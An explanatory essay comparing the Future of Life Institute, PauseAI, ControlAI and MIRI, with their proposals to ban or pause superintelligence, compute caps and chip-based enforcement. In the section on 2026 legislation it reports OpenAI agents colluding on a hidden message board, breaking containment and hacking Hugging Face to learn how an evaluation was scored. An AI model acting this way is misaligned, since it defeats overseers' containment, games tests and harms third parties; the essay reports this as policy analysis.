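# Four campaigns to stop frontier AI: the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI compared

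## The four organisations and what they want to stop

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are non-profit organisations that want governments to stop some or all work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to, starting from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). All four organisations think that building one could lead to human extinction.

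They agree much less on the halt itself. PauseAI wants a pause that would end once stated conditions are met. ControlAI wants a legal ban, which need not include terms for lifting it. FLI wants a ban with conditions attached, and MIRI wants an international agreement. They also differ on which AI development to stop. A law against building superintelligence could leave much of today's AI industry running, while a low cap on the size of training runs would stop much of what the leading companies do now.

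### A funder, a protest movement, a lobby and a research institute

FLI is part think tank and part grantmaker. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry, and volunteers ran it at first. Aguirre is now president and chief executive, and Tegmark chairs the board. FLI's *Our people* page listed 38 staff in July 2026, 20 of them in policy, with people assigned to the US states, the EU, the UN, the UK, Korea and the Middle East. FLI also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its staff page still included a passage arguing for safety research instead of holding AI back. FLI still supports that research, but it now also wants to hold AI back, at least where superintelligence is concerned.

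PauseAI is a volunteer movement. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its legal body, a Dutch foundation with charity status, was set up in February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Meindertsma now chairs the board. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had led the French chapter, became chief executive around December 2025, as announced in PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The central leadership team has six people. Most of the movement belongs to about a dozen national chapters, from Canada to Kenya. The American chapter, PauseAI US, has its own executive director, Holly Elmore, and runs its own campaigns.

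It is hard to say how many people that adds up to. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 at around 1,000, but turnout on one day is a loose guide to membership. Money is tight. At Christmas 2025 the movement appealed for €21,000 to fund volunteer stipends and small grants. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups in general very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field, though Gates founded one such group and is not neutral.

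ControlAI is a lobbying group that Andrea Miotti founded and still runs. Built In's company directory entry, *ControlAI*, gives the founding year as 2023. Its staff draft bills, brief lawmakers and journalists, and make videos. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a non-profit company in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that lets a non-profit make lobbying its main business. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post published under the pseudonym lgonza, counts 9 to 15 full-time staff over 2025 and early 2026, about three of them working on the UK Parliament. The post was written by members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and it argues that the group achieves a lot with few people, so they had some reason to count low. But ControlAI's own team page listed nine people in May 2026, which is consistent with that count.

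MIRI is the oldest of the four. *Malo Bourgon*, the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of MIRI's chief executive, dates the organisation to 2000 and says its research helped establish the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Until about 2022, MIRI's staff worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. According to MIRI (2025), they have since turned to warning of the danger, most visibly through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares. MIRI's *Team* page lists 26 leaders and staff. About seven people work on communications, and a separate governance team drafts agreements and studies how to verify them.

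MIRI also has far more money than PauseAI. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and that December it set out to raise $6 million but got $3.4 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports two large gifts early in 2026: $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

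### How companies make a frontier model

The demands attach to different stages of the work, so the stages matter.

Developers begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are random at first. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, or token. A training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand, and developers cannot tell what the network has learned simply by reading its parameters. MIRI's staff describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

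The next stage is post-training, which trains an existing model further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and the training program strengthens the tendencies that led to success. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that works on its own for hours. It can make a model much more capable without repeating the first stage, so developers could get around a rule that counted only the first stage.

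Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total for the first stage at about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta published the figures for the largest version of its Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

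6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each NVIDIA H100 chip that Meta used in that run performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip would have needed about 3,000 years to finish. Meta ran up to 16,000 at once, which cuts the time to about ten weeks if nothing breaks. Frontier runs since then have been larger.

Advocates of a halt think it could be enforced because of this dependence on chips. Sixteen thousand specialised chips fill a building, draw a lot of power and come from a very narrow supply chain, so they are easier to monitor and restrict than an idea for a better training method, which can travel in a short paper or in somebody's head. PauseAI points out that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips, and that ASML has already blocked some exports on national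 security grounds.

PauseAI's proposal would pause the training of new frontier models. MIRI's draft agreement covers both training runs and the clusters of chips used for them. FLI and ControlAI instead want to prohibit anyone from building a superintelligent system. ControlAI's bill also covers what it calls precursors, the resources, skills and research aims that bring such a system closer.

### The argument they share

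The four organisations argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that competition keeps any company or country from stopping alone, and that governments must therefore act together.

The worry about control follows from how training works. Rewarding a network for good results on test tasks shapes its behaviour on those tasks, but it does not tell developers what the network will aim for elsewhere. People can usually notice and correct faults in today's systems, but a system better than every human at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might prevent the correction. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that no method exists to contain or control such a system, and that building one anywhere could cause human extinction. It defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, which is a different test from outperforming people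 at cognitive tasks, though one system might well pass both. MIRI makes the stronger claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. FLI's Aguirre is more conditional, writing in an endorsement on ControlAI's site that anyone who is going to build superintelligence would first need to ensure that it is safe.

One can accept that nobody has a method today and still reject a halt. Many researchers at the AI companies expect to work out control as they go, by studying each generation of models before they build the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can only learn this way if they survive their mistakes, and that humanity would not survive a serious mistake with a superintelligence. The campaigners and the companies probably disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones, which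 nobody has yet been able to test directly.

The point about competition is less disputed. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and one of those rivals builds the system anyway. The same goes for countries. If the harm would reach everyone wherever the system was built, stopping alone adds little safety. But competition also makes a joint halt hard to keep, since each party would gain by cheating while the others held back. An agreement would need a way to check that its members comply, which is why MIRI's governance team spends much of its time studying whether outsiders can monitor chips.

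The argument leaves open where to stop. If people could recognise superintelligence shortly before it arrived, banning only superintelligence itself might be enough. If abilities jump without warning, development has to stop at a lower level of capability. The same holds if AI systems take over the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because the final steps to superintelligence could then happen very quickly.

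### How the demands reached legislatures in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. This was far from an attempt to seize power, but the agents had worked together to get past their containment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

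The same press release, from 3 September, said the companies had promised to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which on 18 August had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These pauses show that a leading company can stop by itself for a couple of weeks, but both times OpenAI also decided by itself when to start again, and the four organisations do not want to leave that decision to a company.

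On 23 September, US Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban put forward by the MP Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI's campaign. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

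Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British and American bills to growing fear of AI systems escaping human control. The July attack was not the only cause, though. In March, as lgonza records, Sobel and other MPs had already tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency.

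The four organisations' own demands, in a line each:

| Organisation | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| FLI | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on training frontier models until their developers can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control |
| ControlAI | A UK law that makes developing superintelligence a crime, as a step towards an international ban |
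| MIRI | An international agreement, led by the United States and China, that caps training far below today's frontier |

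## The Future of Life Institute's demands: a conditional ban and immediate regulation

FLI first asked for a halt in March 2023, when its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The companies did not stop. In October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a joint letter on AI licensing that asked for three specific US policies, according to *FLI Open Letters*. FLI still demands both a stop to more powerful systems and rules for the companies building the present ones, though the details have changed a good deal.

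The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks FLI's pause letter did harm. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he writes that for years afterwards opponents used it to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if all of them had wanted an immediate pause.

Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) sets out a standing policy that goes much further than the letter. It was published in May 2024 and was still on FLI's website in August 2026. FLI supports a pause on new frontier training runs until adequate oversight and safety rules exist. It argues that each run is an experiment, because nobody can predict what the next generation of systems will be able to do. It also supports a moratorium on superintelligence for "at least 15 years", a number it does not explain. Ending the moratorium would also require developers to provide provable safety guarantees and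 the world to deliberate and consent. FLI asks for licensing, auditing and liability. It dismisses "responsible scaling", the companies' own policies of pausing if they see danger, as voluntary promises that would take effect too late.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI launched the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its only demand is a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

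A paragraph of context above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser "most" instead of "essentially all". FLI's website dates the release five months after the launch. The gap between the definitions could be wide. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but was poor at reading a diagram might well be a superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the statement's.

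A regulator applying the sentence would have to work out most of the details. It sets no compute threshold, so it is unclear which training runs the ban would stop. Developers cannot be sure what a run will produce until they have done it, so a ban on every run that might produce a superintelligence would also stop many that would not. If regulators waited for proof instead, they would act only after somebody had built one. FLI names no body to enforce the prohibition, and signatories could have national laws, a treaty or a UN agency in mind. The sentence also sets no timetable, not even the fifteen-year minimum from FLI's own policy, so the ban could end next year if scientists and the public were persuaded by then.

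The sentence also leaves open whether the ban applies to today's models. Mowshowitz, who signed it, interprets it as prohibiting only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so ordinary AI development could continue. He adds that the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within a few years, and if they are right, the ban would barely affect the industry for now. One of those critics, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, nevertheless called it a "Stop AI" letter.

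Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected more carefully. He argued that any workable version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign than the one-sentence statement, because it would need a global organisation with enormous power to stop everyone else. He said he would have kept quiet about an unconditional call never to build superintelligence, but the conditional wording worried him more because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. His concern has some merit, since scientists would presumably reach a consensus on safety by experimenting on increasingly capable systems, and a strict ban might forbid those experiments.

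Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police, and he was surely right, because an inspector can see a ten-year-old in a factory but cannot tell whether a half-finished training run will end in superintelligence. But Tegmark's point holds as a defence of making the demand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the statement but said it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

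### Anthony Aguirre's plan

Aguirre had already done a good part of that work. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, published seven months before the statement, argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence and to AGI (artificial general intelligence), while companies go on building what he calls Tool AI. People often define AGI as human-level AI. Aguirre finds this too vague and breaks it into autonomy, generality and intelligence:

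- A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with real effects and little human supervision, as a self-driving car does.
- It is strong in generality if it can do many kinds of task outside its specific training. GPT-4 qualified.
- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies although it does only one thing.

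He thinks institutions can manage a system with one or two of these properties. The most acute risks come from systems with all three, the combination that would also let companies replace people wholesale.

The plan's outright ban attaches to computation, because Aguirre wants a line that inspectors can measure. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total that goes into any model, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running one. Set against the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1:

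10²⁷ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁵) ≈ 26

A company could use about 26 times as much computation as Meta did before it reached the cap. As of March 2025, no one had trained a system that reached it. The speed limit is meant to stop an AI system from thinking and acting too fast for people to keep up. Aguirre roughly estimates that a thousand H100 chips run at about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the limit would allow one system to use around 100,000 chips.

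In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts data preparation and post-training towards a model's total computation. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. He leaves out trial models that people inspect and discard, which is reasonable for a single failed run, though a company could learn a lot from thousands of them.

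The cap would also become less restrictive over time. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI followed the same trend, then after five years a developer could do within the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP what had earlier taken 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as much computation, which is nearly 10²⁹ FLOP. He would therefore let an international agency lower the limit as methods improve, and raise it if developers can offer something like provable safety. He concedes that computation might eventually become a poor measure.

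To enforce the limits, he would use the chips themselves. Each AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key with which it signs messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use those messages to license a fixed amount of computation at a time, so that a model stops when the licence runs out. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips a chip may connect to, and it could check where the chip is. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a request with a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

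In Aguirre's example of a rollout, the US government first asks every company that is based in America, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new run above the cap. It also tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to follow. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chipmakers must build in the controls. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This plan goes far beyond the one-sentence statement on superintelligence, and it depends heavily on the US and Chinese governments each deciding that they do not want to build superintelligence.

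The rest of the plan covers systems below the caps. Aguirre would start with liability, because legislators can change it faster than they can create a regulator. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Anyone who creates or operates a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full damages from any company involved, and the companies would then divide the amount among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or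 that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

Tiered licensing would follow. Several tiers depend on a safety case, which is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
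| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre would make developers get permission to train AGI and face ruinous lawsuits if it did harm, rather than ban it by name. He hopes companies would then leave it alone until they could make it safe. The summary of *Keep The Future Human* on the essay's website is firmer, saying that systems with all three properties "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July can work at length without supervision, and the best of today's agents probably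 count as strong in all three properties. If so, the plan would already require government approval before anyone trained their successors.

FLI has not adopted this plan as policy, and it is not campaigning for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. In his acknowledgements, Aguirre calls the essay his own opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but not a statement of it. Still, it is fair to read the essay as a worked example of what FLI's leadership has in mind, because Aguirre runs the organisation, several of its staff commented on the draft, and FLI announced it on its home page as a paper from "FLI's Anthony Aguirre".

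### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next text was written for a coalition. Its drafters met in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026, and FLI published it on 4 March. Signatories endorse the "spirit" of 33 principles. Many concern children, privacy, jobs and monopolies, and only one concerns a ban on superintelligence.

That principle repeats the October demand with a small change. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) keeps the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", where the earlier statement used "will be done". Taken literally, the new condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company in a hurry will use it. FLI may not have intended the difference, but a legislator drafting a bill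 would have to choose between the two wordings.

Other principles go further than the October statement. One would forbid developers to design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This ban has no conditions for lifting it and covers systems far short of superintelligence. Another principle requires an off-switch on powerful systems. The declaration also calls for an independent body to review a highly autonomous system before development starts if it is not obvious that people can control it. The body would have real authority to prohibit the system. That would answer, in outline, a question the October statement left open, but the declaration does not specify who would sit on the body or what would count as highly autonomous.

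Under the declaration, developers would be liable for defects, false claims about what a system can do and inadequate safety controls. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. The declaration's "No Liability Shield" clause would stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their AI.

### What FLI asked for in the autumn of 2026

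By September, the July attack had led heads of government to discuss loss of control of AI. In the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump opposed any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed leaders' concern about AI and listed four steps for every country to take immediately.

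The first item on his list is licensing, which would require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it. The earlier check matters because the July attack took place during a test, and a rule that applied only at release might well not have covered it. But a guarantee is a very high standard. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no honest company could get a licence to develop one, and the licensing scheme would work as a ban. For weaker systems, the effect would depend on how much proof the regulator required.

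He also asks for liability for AI companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause "significant harm". This is a lower threshold than the catastrophic harm in the declaration, so it could expose executives to prosecution over much more ordinary failures.

The demand closest to a halt is that governments stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He also wants countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets. A country could do this without waiting for a treaty. A small country would have little leverage because a company could leave, but losing a market the size of the EU would hurt the company.

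Four days later FLI's global policy director replied to a joint call from heads of state for international control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to invest in hardware verification, the technology for checking what AI chips are doing, so that a future deal between the United States and China would be enforceable. He also insisted that governments must not give AI companies a liability shield, which here means legal protection, unlike the clause of the same name in the declaration.

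The two statements differ slightly on recursive self-improvement. Aguirre wants to halt its development. Brakel wants pressure on companies to limit its use until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, and he mentions no test of public support. Neither man's list includes a ban on superintelligence.

FLI did not mention one after the US midterm elections in November either. Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, announced that voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails now" and had rebuked candidates who took Silicon Valley's money. Candidates who favoured regulation did do well, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, caution that it is unclear how far AI decided the congressional races. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of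 other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living. A vote for a candidate who backs AI regulation is also weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence.

FLI's newest demand is aimed at Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before the company's stock market debut, Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing towards a technology it calls dangerous. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the statement, not FLI. The statement contains no specific policy, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre said Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding law that makes its competitors stop too. Such a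 law would address the problem of stopping alone, although Anthropic would still have to stop before the law existed.

### Asking for a ban and for regulation

FLI is open to the charge that nobody can tell what it wants, because its current documents variously call for a ban on superintelligence, licensing of AI companies like that in other industries, and a pause on new frontier training. Even Hardin's launch press release describes the proposal inconsistently. Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. A politician who favours guardrails could pass a mild licensing law and claim FLI's support, while an opponent could cite the ban and treat every licensing proposal as the first step towards it.

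FLI's people reasonably answer that regulation normally bans a product until somebody shows that it is safe. In a debate with Ball hosted by Liron Shapira, Tegmark argued that treating AI like any other industry would mean requiring companies to show an "FDA for AI" that they met safety standards. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, does not let a company sell a new drug while the company is still finding out whether the drug is safe. On this view, a proper licensing system would produce the same ban if anyone applied to build a superintelligence today, so Russell and Tegmark would be describing the same policy in different words. The comparison is weaker for development, because a drug company may make and test a compound under supervision before approval, whereas FLI wants to stop superintelligence before anyone has made it.

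Keep the Future Human also makes a practical argument for combining a ban with regulation. Aguirre separates what governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they must manage, the powerful general AI that already exists. Prohibition needs a precise definition and eventually agreement between rivals, because a company can move its work to a country without the ban. Liability and licensing can start in one country now, and they would also produce some of what a ban needs, such as records of how much computation each company uses. Asking for both gives FLI something to offer legislators before the great powers agree on a ban, without having to trust regulators never to approve the system it most wants to stop.

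I think the two demands are compatible on paper, but recursive self-improvement makes it hard to keep them apart.

FLI wants a rule that makes existing companies halt AI self-improvement now, because the process could lead to superintelligence, but it has not settled what counts as self-improvement. In its November attack on Anthropic, FLI defined it as "AI that can build itself" and said, as evidence, that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. If AI-written code counts, a halt would stop much of the daily work at a leading AI company. The declaration's narrower phrase, "autonomously self-improve", might leave most of that work alone as long as people still directed it.

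## PauseAI's global pause on training beyond GPT-4

PauseAI's proposal is based on the size of a training run, so it does not have to decide what counts as self-improvement. The movement kept the GPT-4 threshold from FLI's 2023 letter but set no time limit. It wants nobody to train more powerful systems "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. The version of 9 October 2024 mentions GPT-4 in its opening sentence (PauseAI, 2024). In February 2025, PauseAI instead called for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", but kept the main numbers the same (PauseAI, 2025). By April 2026, it had named the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency and added a right for large coalitions of countries to veto deployments (PauseAI, 2026).

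### What would trigger the pause

Under the October 2024 text, countries would allow the training of a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has more than 10¹² parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Its abilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

In the 2025 version, the last condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This threshold still corresponds to GPT-4, for which OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%.

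The computation limit usually bites first. At six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 reaches the limit at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.07 × 10¹¹ parameters

or about 107 billion, roughly a tenth of the parameter limit. The parameter limit matters for models that use only part of their network at a time. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has just over a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them on each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would break the rule by its size alone.

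The condition on abilities is meant to cover small models, which better data or training methods can make dangerous. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks* concedes that a cap on abilities is tricky to enforce, since developers cannot reliably predict abilities in advance. An exam score sets a definite limit, but a developer could stay under it with a model that was very good at breaking into computers and poor at history.

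PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but deliberately leaves "narrow" undefined. It worries that a very powerful narrow model might pick up general abilities, as an image generator might if it learned to draw working code. It relies instead on the three conditions and on most narrow models being small, so in practice the exemption is for small models. Under the 2025 wording, a model of protein structures that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train would count as "general".

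### A treaty and an agency

In 2024 PauseAI wanted a summit to produce a treaty that all UN member states would sign. By February 2025 three AI safety summits had produced no binding agreement, so PauseAI asked for a new way of making treaties. It wanted a process that was fast, involved both the United States and China, won the support of all countries and gave none of them a veto.

It is hard to see how a process could meet all of these requirements. A treaty binds only the countries that join it. If the United States refused, the others could go ahead, but they could not close OpenAI by outvoting the United States. They would need other leverage, such as sanctions or control over the chip supply. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that a small group of countries often starts a treaty and others join later, and gives as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the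 gases that damaged the ozone layer. Those bans required the great powers to give up much less than a pause on AI training would.

PauseAI models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. PauseAI's agency would be much more powerful because it would approve or refuse individual training runs, whereas the IAEA leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters as an example of where approval might start. OpenAI's GPT-2 was larger than that in 2019, and university groups train models of this size, so the agency would have to review many applications from groups that pose no danger.

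The agency would also approve deployments after red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave) and tests for dangerous capabilities. PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone and wants oversight during training.

To catch forbidden training runs, inspectors would visit chip factories, track chip sales, and have the chips report where they are and how they are being used. They would also inspect data centres and AI developers, monitor electricity use and trace large payments. Rewards for whistleblowers would help uncover violations that inspectors cannot see from outside, such as a company splitting one big run into several that look small.

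PauseAI's limit is low enough to make this difficult. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second that Meta got from each H100 chip:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 800 years on one chip

Eight hundred chips could reach the limit in a year, and about 3,200 could reach it in three months. Eight hundred is a twentieth of the number Meta used, and with cooling they draw about a megawatt, as many ordinary factories do. Anyone monitoring electricity use would probably miss them, so detection would depend mostly on tracking chips.

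### Copyright, liability, research papers and better chips

PauseAI also proposes two measures that would slow AI development without forbidding it. The first is a ban on training on copyrighted material, which would deprive developers of much of their data and, PauseAI thinks, slow the growth of inequality. The second would make a model's creators liable for crimes that people commit with it. This is broader than the liability Aguirre proposes for the most capable systems, because a developer could be liable for the crimes of a fraudster who used an ordinary chatbot to write emails.

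PauseAI proposes long-term measures because it expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, and that inspectors could not find them all. It suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms and of methods for running models more efficiently. It gives the example of the Transformer, the network design published in 2017 that nearly all recent language models use. It also suggests limiting hardware improvements, including advances in lithography, chip design, and photonic and quantum computers.

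In the proposal, PauseAI only asks governments to "consider" these limits. It goes further on its page about how a pause might go wrong, where it supports pausing the relevant hardware and algorithmic improvements but accepts that algorithms are harder to police. In 2024 it compared enforcing a publication ban to enforcing bans on illegal pornography. By 2026 it was using a better comparison, biosecurity, where scientists already withhold some dangerous results. A publication ban would still not stop laboratories from discovering the same method independently.

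### Should one country pause first?

In both versions of its proposal, PauseAI calls on individual countries to pause right now, especially the United States, or even just California, because nearly all the leading companies are there. It adds that nobody can expect a country to hold back for long while its rivals continue. Its *Theory of Change* says not to expect a local pause at all. In mid-2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, described the demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause".

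It is consistent to think that a country should pause while doubting that it will, and a short American pause might start negotiations. But PauseAI also says that a national pause might be worse than no pause if it lets worse actors reach AGI first. If that is right, an American pause would be a gamble on other countries following, and PauseAI does not say how long the United States should wait for them.

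The 2026 wording removes the contradiction by giving up the national pause, and recent campaigns are in line with it. In February the movement demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open treaty negotiations. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that the movement's French chapter, Pause IA, had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. Similarly, Anthropic said a real pause would require developers in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

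A single country could slow AI development in all the others by restricting the supply of chips. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used in training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the entire AI industry would pause. That is an exaggeration, since developers could keep training for years on the chips they already own. But the Dutch government could slow American and Chinese developers together by restricting ASML, so it would not have to worry about handing the lead to either. It would have to accept a large loss for one of its biggest companies, and probably a furious reaction from the US government.

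### Models that are already past the line

Many models have passed GPT-4 since 2023. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 3.8 times as much computation to train as PauseAI's limit allows, and anyone can download it.

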